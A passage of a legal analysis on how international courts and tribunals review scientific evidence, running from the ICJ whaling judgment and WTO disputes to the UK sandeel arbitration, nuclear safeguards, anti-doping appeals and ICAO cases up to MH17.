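Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. It attributed the shortfall in minke whales to a fire on its main ship and to sabotage by the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, an anti-whaling group. The Court thought sabotage could have reduced some catches but noted that Japan had taken only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the sabotage incidents it cited.

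Japan argued that a smaller catch did not ruin the research, because the programme could run for longer or accept less accuracy. This was probably true, but it damaged Japan's case, because if half as many whales could produce useful results, Japan needed another reason for a target of 850. Japan also said that it could build its competition model with non-lethal data on fin and humpback whales, which suggested that it did not strictly need to kill them. It had changed neither its objectives nor its targets in all those years.

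The programme had no end date, and there was little evidence that its researchers worked with other institutions. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed JARPA II's objectives.

### Finding gaps without choosing a theory

On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits for JARPA II did not fall within Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more for the programme. Without deciding whether the programme was commercial, the Court held that the moratorium covers all whaling outside Article VIII except subsistence whaling by aboriginal peoples. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium by setting catch limits above zero. By thirteen votes to three, the Court found that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan to the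 Scientific Committee for comment.

A judge can see without training in marine biology that 50 is less than 131, that a review after six years cannot assess a twelve-year study, and that Japan gave different reasons for the same choice. Where the findings did depend on expertise, the Court mostly relied on points that Japan's expert had conceded or that Japan had left unanswered. For example, Mangel said that a smaller catch could achieve nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him. The Court took no side where the experts disagreed, such as on the value of whales' ear plugs and stomach contents.

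The Court did not find that the target of 850 was wrong, so a fuller plan with the same target might have passed.

### The dissents

Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voted against the main findings. The Court issued summaries of their reasons with the judgment.

Owada, who is Japanese, thought that the majority had made a scientific assessment while denying it. He argued that if "reasonable" had a legal meaning, the convention left the judgement mainly to the good faith of the state doing the research, and that if it had a scientific meaning, the Court was not qualified to apply it. He traced the standard to the WTO's hormones appeal, where the Appellate Body had used it to stop panels from redoing a state's work. In his view, the ICJ had taken the standard out of context and used it to conduct de novo review.

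Owada would have asked whether the programme rested on coherent reasoning and had support from respectable specialists, even if most scientists disagreed. He also started from a strong presumption in Japan's favour, and said Australia should have had to prove the programme unreasonable.

Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, applied almost the same test and reached the opposite result. He asked whether coherent scientific reasoning could justify the decision, not whether the decision was right. He found that the Japanese authorities had given little or no consideration to the central choices, including the use of lethal methods and the sample sizes. His opinion is a good answer to the charge of de novo review, because a court can find that a state never gave reasons for a choice without making that choice for the state.

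Owada's objection about the burden of proof is harder to answer. The burden of proof is separate from the standard of review, but the Court's conclusion combined them. It concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that the programme was reasonable, so any gap in the explanation counted against Japan. At the WTO, by contrast, the complaining state must first make out a case. The ICJ's approach is still defensible because Japan was relying on an exception. Japan was also the only party that knew how it had chosen its numbers, and the Court heard from none of the scientists who had designed the programme.

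Judge Abraham would have applied a more lenient standard. He thought the Court should have asked whether the programme's means were manifestly unsuited to its aims or its samples manifestly excessive, and he found that neither was the case. In his view, the majority had raised only doubts, which were not enough to deny that the programme was for science. He also thought that the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine what the state was trying to do, and that ruling against Japan implied bad faith, which courts must not presume. Under his test, a state would rarely lose a case because an explanation was missing.

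Yusuf, who in 2010 had wanted the Court to appoint experts, now thought the Court was doing work that belonged to the Scientific Committee. He objected that the test was not in the convention. He would instead have applied Article VIII itself, the rules on submitting permits and the IWC's guidelines. He also noted that the committee had reviewed JARPA II without recommending against it and later found some of its data useful. The committee's assessment shows that the programme produced some science, but it does not explain the number of whales.

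Judge Xue agreed with the majority that the permits fell outside Article VIII, but for somewhat different reasons. She thought the Court should have paid more attention to money, because a sample size that depends on the need to raise funds is not objectively reasonable. But she also held that flawed research can still be scientific, so technical faults did not turn JARPA II into commercial whaling. She would have let Japan correct those faults at the Scientific Committee's next review. She identified a weakness in the Court's reasoning, which moved from a poorly explained sample size to a breach of the ban on commercial whaling without finding that the whaling was commercial.

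### Should the Court have defined science?

Legal scholars have criticised the Court for leaving "scientific research" undefined. In *The ICJ Whaling Case*, Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) call the test circular because both of its steps use the phrase without defining it. They also think the test lets states set the limits of their own obligations. For example, a state could announce a study of how eating whale meat affects public health, and killing whales would then be a reasonable method. They add that a state cannot know in advance whether its programme is lawful, since the Court relied on years of catches and results.

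They would have preferred the Court to start from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, as the rules of interpretation require, and to take advice from independent experts under Article 50. They suggest marine scientists who do not work on whaling, because whale researchers might be too divided to help. The Court could then weigh how much a programme contributes to science against how commercial it is.

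On the other side, Gogarty and Lawrence quote an article in *Science* by William de la Mare, Nick Gales and Marc Mangel, who called the Court's approach "a model for separating scientific matters and the nonscientific agenda". All three had advised Australia or testified for it in the case, so their approval is not independent. But their argument has merit, because scientists do not agree on a definition of science, and judges who adopted one would have had to take a side. The Court could rule against Japan without defining science because it held Japan to its own objectives and calculations.

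The complaint about hindsight is also weaker than it looks, because the mismatch between 50 and 131, the conflict between six and twelve years, and the lack of a study of non-lethal methods could all be seen in the 2005 plan. Only the comparison with actual catches and results depended on later evidence.

The proposal to ask experts how much a programme contributes to science is open to the objection that the WTO Appellate Body raised in 2008, because the Court would be using them to judge scientific merit. Independent experts could still have helped with narrower questions, such as what a sample of 50 fin whales could show.

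The whale meat study is a more troubling example. The state would still have to explain how many whales the study needed, but it could choose a question that needs a great many. The Court noted that JARPA II's objectives fell within the IWC's research categories, but it never said that an objective must do so. Such a requirement might exclude some pretexts.

### What Japan did next

Japan said it was deeply disappointed but would abide by the judgment. It continued whaling in the North Pacific under a separate research programme. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about the sea's living resources from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. It then returned to the Antarctic with a new programme, NEWREP-A. According to Gogarty and Lawrence, Japan planned to kill about 4,000 whales over twelve years, or 333 a year, well under half of JARPA II's target.

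Members of the IWC's Scientific Committee wrote in *Nature* that Japan had not meaningfully changed its plans, while Japan said it had given due regard to the committee's recommendations. The ICJ could not rule on whether Japan had explained the numbers in its new plan any better, because Japan had excluded such disputes from the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 Japan left the IWC, ended its Antarctic hunts and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

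## 2015–2026: Later rulings on risk assessments and the best available science

After the whaling case, the WTO's Appellate Body decided a few more scientific disputes, including one about radioactive contamination in fish, before it lost the members it needed to hear appeals. Since then, WTO panels, arbitrators under regional trade agreements, and the ICJ have issued the rulings.

### Radioactive fish and a three-part level of protection

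The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant released radioactive material into the Pacific. South Korea banned fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures and demanded tests for other radioactive elements whenever Japanese food contained traces of caesium. Japan challenged these measures at the WTO, arguing mainly that they restricted trade more than necessary because testing for caesium alone would protect Koreans equally well. It did not argue that the measures lacked a scientific basis.

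Whether that was true depended on how much protection Korea wanted. Korea said it wanted radioactivity in food to stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, exposure to be as low as reasonably achievable, and each person's dose from food to stay below 1 millisievert a year. The WTO panel accepted this three-part description of Korea's level of protection, but then asked mainly whether caesium testing would keep the dose below 1 millisievert. It decided that testing would, and ruled for Japan.

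In *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2019), the WTO's Appellate Body largely reversed the panel's ruling because the panel had not properly considered the other two parts of Korea's level of protection. The Appellate Body did not decide whether caesium testing was good enough, and Korea's restrictions stayed in place.

Brewster and Fischer, a lawyer and an economist, describe Korea's victory as procedural, which is accurate in that nobody established that the fish was dangerous. But the case also shows that a panel can override a state's decision without questioning its science. The 1 millisievert limit was the only numerical part of Korea's policy. By judging Japan's alternative against that limit, the panel in effect replaced Korea's chosen level of protection with a less strict one.

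### An appeals body without members

Eight months later the Appellate Body stopped working. The United States had blocked new appointments, accusing it of overstepping its mandate, and by 11 December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case. The United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Trade lawyers call any appeal filed since December 2019 an "appeal into the void" because nobody can hear it. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), and the WTO recorded four in the past year.

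In 2020, some members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA (Zhou, *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*). MPIA participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. The legal basis is Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which lets consenting states choose arbitration.

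To finish within 90 days, MPIA arbitrators may propose that the parties drop any claim that the WTO panel failed to make an objective assessment of the facts under Article 11. The proposal is not binding, but a state that agreed to it could no longer use Article 11 to challenge how a panel had handled its scientific experts, as Europe did in 2008.

By March 2026 the MPIA covered 61 WTO members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO release *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* (EIN Presswire). One appeal was about anti-dumping duties on frozen fries and the other about court orders in patent cases, so neither concerned an SPS measure. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, and the total reaches 61 because the EU's 27 member states count separately. The list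 includes China, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, India or South Korea.

The MPIA's members call it temporary, but Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expected the Appellate Body to stay inoperative for years. The WTO's director-general said that reform talks were moving "much more slowly than we'd like", as reported in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (November 2026).

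### Avocados and the test of legitimate science

WTO panels continued to apply the Appellate Body's case law in its absence. In April 2015, Costa Rica halted avocado imports from several countries because of avocado sunblotch viroid, which damages avocado trees and their fruit. A viroid is an infectious particle simpler than a virus. According to Mondaq, Costa Rica called for a pest risk analysis, said the viroid was not present on its territory, and later that year imposed certification requirements specific to Mexican avocados. Mexico began a WTO case in 2017.

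In *Costa Rica – Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico*, a WTO panel adopted procedures for consulting scientific experts and issued its report on 13 April 2022. Costa Rica defended its rules with two reports assessing the risk. The panel reviewed the reports' underlying science and the assessor's reasoning separately, following the distinction the Appellate Body had drawn in 2010.

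The underlying science had usually been the easier part of the case for the defending state. Some scholars had inferred from the 2008 hormones ruling that states were fairly free to choose their sources, since a minority view could be enough. This panel decided that several of the materials Costa Rica had relied on did not qualify as legitimate science, and it concluded that the restrictions were not based on a proper risk assessment. Reuters reported that Costa Rica accepted the decision, although it could have appealed through the MPIA, to which it and Mexico both belonged.

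Mexico also tried to prove that the viroid was already present in Costa Rica, according to Kobayashi's *Costa Rica — Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico*, a summary for Japan's economy ministry. The panel rejected the attempt because it doubted the reliability of the laboratory analysis and the accuracy and relevance of the results. Mexico had to prove this claim because the panel was deciding the fact for itself. Costa Rica only had to show that its assessors had worked from legitimate science and reasoned properly, but it failed to do so.

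### Mexico's corn without a risk assessment

Two years later Mexico lost a similar case. A February 2023 decree banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas and required government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has its own chapter on SPS measures.

In *Mexico – Measures Concerning Genetically Engineered Corn*, Mexico argued that its people eat far more corn than Americans do, and eat it in less processed forms, so assessments made elsewhere might understate the risk. It also cited studies suggesting that genetically modified corn, or residues of the herbicide glyphosate on it, could be harmful. In December 2024, a panel of three arbitrators found that Mexico had not based its measures on a risk assessment that met the agreement's requirements, or on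 relevant scientific principles. Mexico withdrew the measures in February 2025.

Mexico's point about diet was a good reason to carry out a new assessment, but Mexico had not investigated the danger thoroughly enough before defending a ban. The same was true of Europe in 1998, when it made its argument about the misuse of hormones.

### Closing the sandeel fishery

The UK was much better prepared for its dispute with the EU over sandeel fishing. Sandeels are small fish that seabirds, marine mammals and larger fish eat, and Danish boats catch them for fishmeal and fish oil. On 26 March 2024 the UK prohibited sandeel fishing in the English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters, to leave more food for predators, especially seabirds. The EU challenged the closure under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed EU–UK relations since Brexit.

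Three arbitrators heard the case, with the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague as their registry. One of them, David Unterhalter, had served on the WTO's Appellate Body. They gave their unanimous decision, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), on 28 April.

The treaty requires each side to base fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to have regard to the principle of applying proportionate and non-discriminatory measures. It also requires arbitrators to make an "objective assessment of the matter", a phrase also found in Article 11 of the WTO's rules.

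The UK government had closed English waters and the Scottish government had closed Scottish waters, each on its own scientific advice. The tribunal therefore reviewed the two closures separately, so that neither government could rely on science it had not used.

### What "best available" and "based on" require

The UK asked the tribunal to follow the ICJ's whaling judgment and leave "scientific" undefined. The tribunal refused, saying that it needed a way to tell scientific advice from other advice. It held that scientific advice should be objective, transparent, based on evidence, and methodologically rigorous by the standards of a scientific discipline. The tribunal did not list peer review as a criterion, and the EU conceded that advice could be scientific without it.

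Advice is "best" if it is better than the other advice available, even if it is imperfect. "Available" covers advice that already exists and advice that the government could reasonably have obtained at the time, so a government can't defend a weak study by declining to ask for a better one.

The UK also argued that the EU could not win without producing scientific evidence of its own. The tribunal disagreed and described two ways to challenge scientific advice. A complaining state can point to better advice, or to more compelling evidence that would have led to better advice. It can also show that the advice itself is so flawed that it could not be the best available. The second way does not require a rival model, but the flaws must be very clear.

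A measure is "based on" advice if there is "a rational or objective relationship" between them. The measure need not conform to the advice, and the government may also weigh other factors. The tribunal said it could not offer its own scientific advice or speculate about how it would have obtained advice. This approach is close to the WTO's stepwise test, which also covers whether the science is legitimate and whether it supports the measure.

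### Attacks on the ecosystem model

The advice behind the English closure came from three public bodies, Natural England, Cefas and the Joint Nature Conservation Committee. It combined a review of the scientific literature with simulations from a computer model of the North Sea ecosystem. The EU accepted the review but challenged the simulations.

Scientists had spent six years developing the model before publishing it in 2007. In 2015 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, approved an updated version as a standard source for its advice. The three bodies then added data up to 2020. Their simulations predicted that closing all UK waters of the North Sea would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7% in about ten years.

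To reach that figure, the advisers had to estimate how much sandeel fishing the closure would stop. They calculated that 58% of the North Sea catch came from UK waters, but they counted only the British and EU catches and left out Norway's. The EU said the correct share was 39%. The UK replied that no public data showed where Norwegian boats had caught their fish.

The tribunal could not work out how the EU had arrived at 39%, or how the UK had arrived at 41% when it tried to reproduce the EU's method. It also did not understand why the advisers had not used ICES data that included Norwegian catches. It said the omission raised questions about the advisers' rigour and had probably led them to overestimate the benefits.

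The tribunal nevertheless rejected the EU's argument. The advisers had also published results for a share of 38%, which reduced the predicted gain in seabirds from 7% to 4%. The model still predicted a benefit, so the tribunal held that the error was not serious enough to disqualify the advice.

The EU's other objections also failed:

| The EU's objection | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| The model put sandeels of all ages in one group, although kittiwakes feed their chicks young fish that the boats don't target | The data needed to split the group were not reasonably obtainable in a usable form, and splitting it might not have changed the results |
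| The advisers combined diving and surface-feeding seabirds in their results, although the model separated them | This was hard to understand, but it did not affect the total for all seabirds |
| The model spread predators evenly across the North Sea | The EU had not shown that the UK had the data to add their real locations |
| The model assumed constant fishing pressure until 2100 | The EU had not proved that the assumption was unwarranted |

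The tribunal said that anyone can find flaws in an ecosystem model, and that rejecting advice for that reason would make such models useless to governments. This is a sensible answer to a list of small defects. But the tribunal also said several times that it could not assess a technical point, and because the EU had to prove its claims, the uncertainty counted against it. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma had criticised the ICJ for the same thing in the *Pulp Mills* case.

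The sandeel tribunal was also more forgiving than the WTO panel that had reviewed Australia's apple rules. That panel rejected a risk analysis for its accumulated flaws without asking whether correcting them would have changed the result. In the sandeel case, both sides agreed that a flaw counted only if it made a material difference. The treaties also differ, since the one in the sandeel case refers to the best available scientific advice, which can still be mediocre.

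### From the advice to a full closure

The EU's second argument did not depend on the model. The EU argued that closing a fishing ground helps predators only if they depend on sandeels and cannot feed elsewhere. In its view, this was true only of kittiwakes raising chicks, which have to stay near their nests. If so, the advice would support closing only the waters around the colonies.

The tribunal compared this argument with the papers ministers had read. The literature described possible benefits for other seabirds, marine mammals and the sandeel stock. ICES had also explained that its catch limits apply to whole stocks and cannot ensure enough food at each feeding ground, so national rules had to do that. The tribunal found an objective relationship between this advice and both closures.

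ICES had also suggested studying how closures could be targeted to bring the most benefit at the least cost. This suggestion supported the EU's case, and a tribunal that required the advice to justify every part of the closed area might have given it more weight. But the EU had to show no rational connection at all, which was much harder than showing that a smaller closure would have been wiser.

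### The right that English ministers overlooked

The English closure failed over fishing access, not seabirds. The treaty gave each side's boats full access to the other's waters during an adjustment period lasting until 30 June 2026, to give fishing fleets some stability after Brexit. The EU argued that the UK had not taken this right into account when it considered whether the closure was proportionate.

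The UK replied that the duty to "have regard to" proportionality applied only to the process of deciding, so ministers who had considered the principle were free to adopt a disproportionate measure. The tribunal took a middle position, holding that ministers must engage with the relevant considerations and give reasons, but that the principle does not determine the result. The tribunal would check whether ministers had left out something so important that the omission distorted their weighing of costs and benefits, but it would not redo that weighing or substitute its own judgment for theirs.

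English ministers had considered the closure's economic effect on EU boats. Their papers estimated that these boats landed £41.2 million worth of sandeels a year, and suggested they could fish for other species or in EU waters. But none of the decision papers mentioned the adjustment period. One asserted in a single sentence that the closure did not contravene any access obligations, and none explained why the closure could not wait until the period ended. The tribunal ruled that this omission had compromised the whole exercise.

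The Scottish papers did set out the adjustment period. They also cited a reason for acting quickly, which was that bird flu had killed large numbers of some seabird species in 2022. The tribunal upheld the Scottish closure.

The tribunal ruled against the English closure because of what was missing from the ministers' papers, not because it cost EU boats much more than the Scottish closure, which cost them an estimated £3.1 million to £4 million a year. English ministers could presumably have lawfully made the same decision again by considering the access right and explaining the urgency. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025), the tribunal required the UK to take the measures necessary to comply. It did not specify those measures.

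### How the tribunal used WTO rulings

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement requires arbitrators to take relevant WTO interpretations into account, and both sides cited Appellate Body reports. The tribunal accepted that WTO law was relevant but relied on it sparingly. It did not decide whether the WTO's rule on shifting the burden of proof applied, because it considered the ordinary rule, that each side must prove the facts it relies on, to be enough.

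On proportionality, the sandeel tribunal found the WTO's case law on whether a measure is "necessary" not particularly helpful. It borrowed the idea of comparing a measure with less restrictive alternatives, but only as an aid to analysis. A WTO panel applying Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement would have had to decide whether a smaller closure could achieve the UK's aims. The tribunal said it could not assess the EU's proposed alternative, partly because the EU had described it too vaguely, and decided the case without doing so.

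### The ICJ and a standing body of experts

In July 2025, the ICJ gave an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The Court relied heavily on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together scientists from around the world to assess published research. The participating states broadly agreed that these reports were the best available science on the causes and effects of climate change, and the Court treated them as such. The judges had also met with IPCC scientists before the hearings.

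The Court did not have to choose a standard of review, because no state had asked it to examine a particular decision and hardly anyone disputed the main findings. The opinion therefore offers little guidance on how judges should review a state's challenge to a finding by a standing expert body.

The IPCC's authority also depends partly on governments approving its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the conclusions later. In the second hormones case, the Appellate Body did not require Europe to accept the view of JECFA, another standing committee. A standing body's report can settle the science when states accept it, but a state that disputes the report may still be entitled to rely on other evidence.

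### Do tribunals avoid rejecting the science?

The later rulings don't fit as well with a common summary of this case law, which is that tribunals rarely reject a state's science and usually fault the link between the science and the measure. The summary fits several of the earlier cases better, including Europe's loss over hormones in 1998, Australia's over apples in 2010 and Japan's over whaling in 2014.

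| Ruling | What happened to the science | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|
| *Korea – Radionuclides* (2019) | Japan did not dispute that the measures had a scientific basis | The WTO panel had considered only part of Korea's level of protection |
| *Costa Rica – Avocados* (2022) | The panel rejected some of it as not legitimate | Costa Rica had no adequate risk assessment |
| Mexico's corn measures (2024) | Mexico cited studies of possible harm | Mexico had no adequate risk assessment |
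| Sandeels, English waters (2025) | The tribunal accepted it despite a probable overestimate | Ministers had overlooked the EU's access rights |
| Sandeels, Scottish waters (2025) | The EU did not challenge the Scottish review | The closure was lawful |

The avocado ruling contradicts the first half of the summary, because the panel rejected some of the science itself. The sandeel ruling contradicts the second half, because the tribunal accepted both the science and its link to the closure but still found a breach. The 2003 apples ruling against Japan was another exception, because the WTO panel decided for itself that the risk was negligible.

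Tribunals prefer to rule on something missing from the record. They need little scientific training to see that a state never assessed the specific risk, never explained a number, or never mentioned a treaty right. The avocado panel went further, but it could consult experts about whether Costa Rica's sources met scientific standards.

Governments' choices may also partly explain the pattern. A complaining state has good reason to build its case on gaps in the record, which are easier to prove than bad science. In the sandeel case, for example, the EU chose not to contest the Scottish scientific review, so the tribunal had no occasion to reject it. A state whose science is plainly poor may also settle before a ruling.

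## Appeals against the findings of technical bodies

In most of the disputes so far, a tribunal reviewed a government's decision about its own territory. Some treaties instead give a technical question to a body shared by all member states, and a state that dislikes the answer has to challenge that body. A shared body has a better claim to impartiality than a national agency, but its mistakes can bind states that never agreed with it. Some treaties allow no challenge, while others let judges hear the whole case again. The WTO falls between these extremes because its Appellate Body could review the findings of WTO panels only on questions of law.

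### Law and fact at the WTO

Losing states got around the ban on factual appeals by alleging that a WTO panel had breached Article 11. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) lists the thresholds that the Appellate Body applied to these claims from 1998 to 2018:

| Dispute | What could establish a breach of Article 11 |
|---|---|
| *EC – Hormones* (1998) | An egregious error that casts doubt on the WTO panel's good faith |
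| *US – Wheat Gluten* (2000) | A finding with no basis in the evidence on record |
| *EC – Large Civil Aircraft* (2011) | No "reasoned and adequate" explanation, too little evidence, or uneven treatment of the evidence |
| *Russia – Commercial Vehicles* (2018) | Incoherent or inconsistent treatment of competing evidence |

By 2011 a WTO panel that had acted in good faith could lose its findings because it had explained them badly.

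The United States argued that the Appellate Body had no authority to apply any of these tests. Article 11 describes what a WTO panel "should" do, and in USTR's view that word creates no duty that an appeals tribunal can enforce. USTR argued that the member states never negotiated a standard for reviewing facts because they had not agreed to such review. It also complained that lower thresholds encouraged losing states to reargue the whole case, which lengthened appeals and contributed to the Appellate Body missing its 90-day deadline. This dispute was one reason the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which left it unable to hear appeals.

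Hart and Murrill (2021), however, explain in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a briefing for the US Congress, that WTO rules do not define an "issue of law", and that applying a legal rule to facts blurs the line between law and fact. Other legal systems that limit appeals to points of law have the same difficulty.

A better defence is that Article 11 would protect nobody if a WTO panel could ignore it without consequence. In the second hormones case, two of the panel's scientists had assessed criticism of their own earlier work. Europe would have had no remedy if it could not have raised this on appeal. The Appellate Body could decide whether the procedure was fair without deciding whether oestradiol causes cancer.

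The American complaint is stronger where the Appellate Body found the facts itself. WTO panels often have to work out what a state's domestic law means, which international lawyers usually treat as a question of fact. In a 2002 dispute over an American law on trademarks linked to property that Cuba had confiscated, the Appellate Body mostly agreed with the panel but interpreted the law independently, which is close to de novo review. The changing thresholds also made it hard to predict how serious a panel's mistake had to be for the Appellate Body to intervene. Hart and Murrill report that scholars have found the Appellate Body inconsistent here too, but add that inconsistency alone does not prove it exceeded its powers.

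### Nuclear safeguards: no appeal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. Under paragraph 19, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, may find that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", and the Board may then report the state to the UN Security Council.

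Paragraph 22 sends disputes about the agreement to three arbitrators, but excludes disputes about a paragraph 19 finding or any action the Board takes because of one. The state therefore has to make its case before the Board makes a finding. The Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, and must consider how much assurance the inspections have already given.

The exclusion probably exists because arbitration would be too slow. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. Under paragraph 22, each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator before the other can ask the ICJ's president to do so, and choosing a chairman can take another 30. A state could therefore take longer to appoint a tribunal than to divert the material.

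The wording of the finding also reduces the need for an appeal. The Board has to conclude only that inspectors cannot rule out diversion, not that a state has diverted anything. A state that refuses access to a site makes the finding more likely to be correct.

The clearest example is North Korea, which told the agency in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and the agency asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 1 April 1993 the Board made the paragraph 19 finding and reported North Korea to the Security Council. Less than six weeks later, the Council called on North Korea to comply.

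North Korea accused the agency of bias and of relying on American intelligence. These are serious objections to a technical finding, but no tribunal could hear them. Although the result came quickly, North Korea still did not comply and kept inspectors out of the two sites.

### Kyoto: due process only

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, set emission limits for industrialised states, and teams of experts reviewed each state's figures. If a team raised a problem that the state did not resolve, the matter could go to the enforcement branch of a compliance committee. The branch had ten members with legal experience and could suspend a state from emissions trading.

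Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a state could appeal to the meeting of all the treaty's parties only against a decision about its emission target, and only if it believed it had been "denied due process". The state had 45 days to appeal, and the decision stood during the appeal. The parties needed a three-quarters majority to override the decision, and they then had to send the case back to the enforcement branch, so a political meeting could not recalculate a state's emissions by vote.

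Croatia brought the only appeal. Its emission limit depended on its emissions in 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia and drew some of its electricity from power stations in other republics. To account for this, Croatia added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its 1990 figure. Its limit for each of five years was 95% of that figure, so the addition amounted to about 16.6 million tonnes of extra permitted emissions.

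The parties to the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol, had approved the addition in 2006. The expert reviewers thought this approval did not extend to the protocol. In November 2009 the enforcement branch agreed and suspended Croatia from emissions trading.

Croatia disagreed with how the branch had read the rules, but it had to present this as a denial of due process. States at the WTO had done much the same when they presented objections to a panel's factual findings as claims under Article 11. The parties discussed the appeal in Cancún in December 2010 without reaching a decision, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. After Croatia accepted the lower figure, the branch restored its trading rights in early 2012. Nobody ever ruled on whether an error of law could count as a denial of due process.

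### Anti-doping: a full rehearing

Athletes get a much broader appeal. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears appeals against doping decisions and can review all the facts and law afresh, which is called de novo review. Under Article 13 of the World Anti-Doping Code, its arbitrators must not defer to the decision under appeal. This makes sense because a positive test can end a career and the federation that imposed the ban may also have prosecuted the case.

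Under Article 3.2.1 of the World Anti-Doping Code, arbitrators presume that an analytical method or cut-off value is scientifically valid if the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been peer reviewed. This means they don't have to validate the same test in every case. An athlete who wants to rebut the presumption must first notify WADA, which can join the case and have the Court of Arbitration for Sport appoint a scientific expert. The presumption shifts the burden of proof on the method to the athlete, but it doesn't require the arbitrators to defer to the federation's finding about the athlete.

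The case of the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu predates this rule and shows what an appeal involves without the presumption. Veerpalu tested positive for human growth hormone in January 2011. The body makes this hormone in several forms, while the manufactured drug contains only one, so laboratories look for an unusual ratio between the forms. WADA had set the cut-off so that about one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed it.

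In March 2013 the CAS arbitrators accepted that the test was reliable, but they overturned Veerpalu's three-year ban because the federation had not proved that the cut-off was also reliable. They criticised the small number of samples behind it, the exclusion of some data and the statistical model. These problems matter because researchers with far fewer than 10,000 samples cannot observe a one-in-10,000 event directly. They have to estimate the cut-off from the shape of a curve, and a small change in the curve can move the cut-off a long way.

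The arbitrators added that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken the hormone. He won because of a weakness in the method that could have helped any athlete who tested positive. WADA's scientists then recalculated the cut-offs with more data. In 2014 other CAS arbitrators accepted the new cut-offs and banned the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka. The presumption entered the Code in 2015.

The Veerpalu ruling is good evidence that a full rehearing can find errors that a procedural check would miss. But it came more than two years after the test, and the arbitrators had to judge an argument about statistical distributions.

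### Civil aviation: appeal to the ICJ

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, decides disputes under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under Article 84, a state may appeal the Council's decision to the ICJ or to an agreed arbitral tribunal. States may not vote in their own disputes, but the Council members who do vote are diplomats and officials who represent their governments, so an appeal gives the parties their first hearing before judges.

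The ICJ heard its first such appeal after India stopped Pakistani aircraft from flying over its territory in 1971. Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council, and India argued that the Council had no jurisdiction. According to the ICJ's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (1972), the Court rejected India's appeal by 14 votes to 2. It also held that it could supervise the Council's decisions on jurisdiction as well as on the merits.

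The second appeal arose after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017. The Council rejected their objections to its jurisdiction by 23 votes to 4, with six abstentions, and gave no reasons. The four states complained of "a manifest lack of due process". The ICJ (2020) said its role was to decide whether the Council's decision "is correct". It first found that the Council had jurisdiction, so it saw no need to consider whether procedural flaws should annul a legally correct decision.

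The ICJ disregarded the procedure once it had checked the result, which is almost the reverse of the Kyoto Protocol's rule that a state could appeal only on procedural grounds. The ICJ's approach works for a question of jurisdiction, which judges can answer from the treaty whatever happened at the Council. It is much less suitable for disputed facts, because a body that ignored half the evidence may have got the facts wrong.

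### Flight MH17

The ICJ now faces that problem. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia at the ICAO Council in March 2022. After written and oral proceedings over several sessions, the Council agreed that the claims were well founded in fact and in law, as ICAO announced in May 2025. In its reasoned decision of 30 June, the Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis* of the convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It also ordered the three states to negotiate in good faith over reparations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU renews MH17 justice call as Russia contests reparations years later*.

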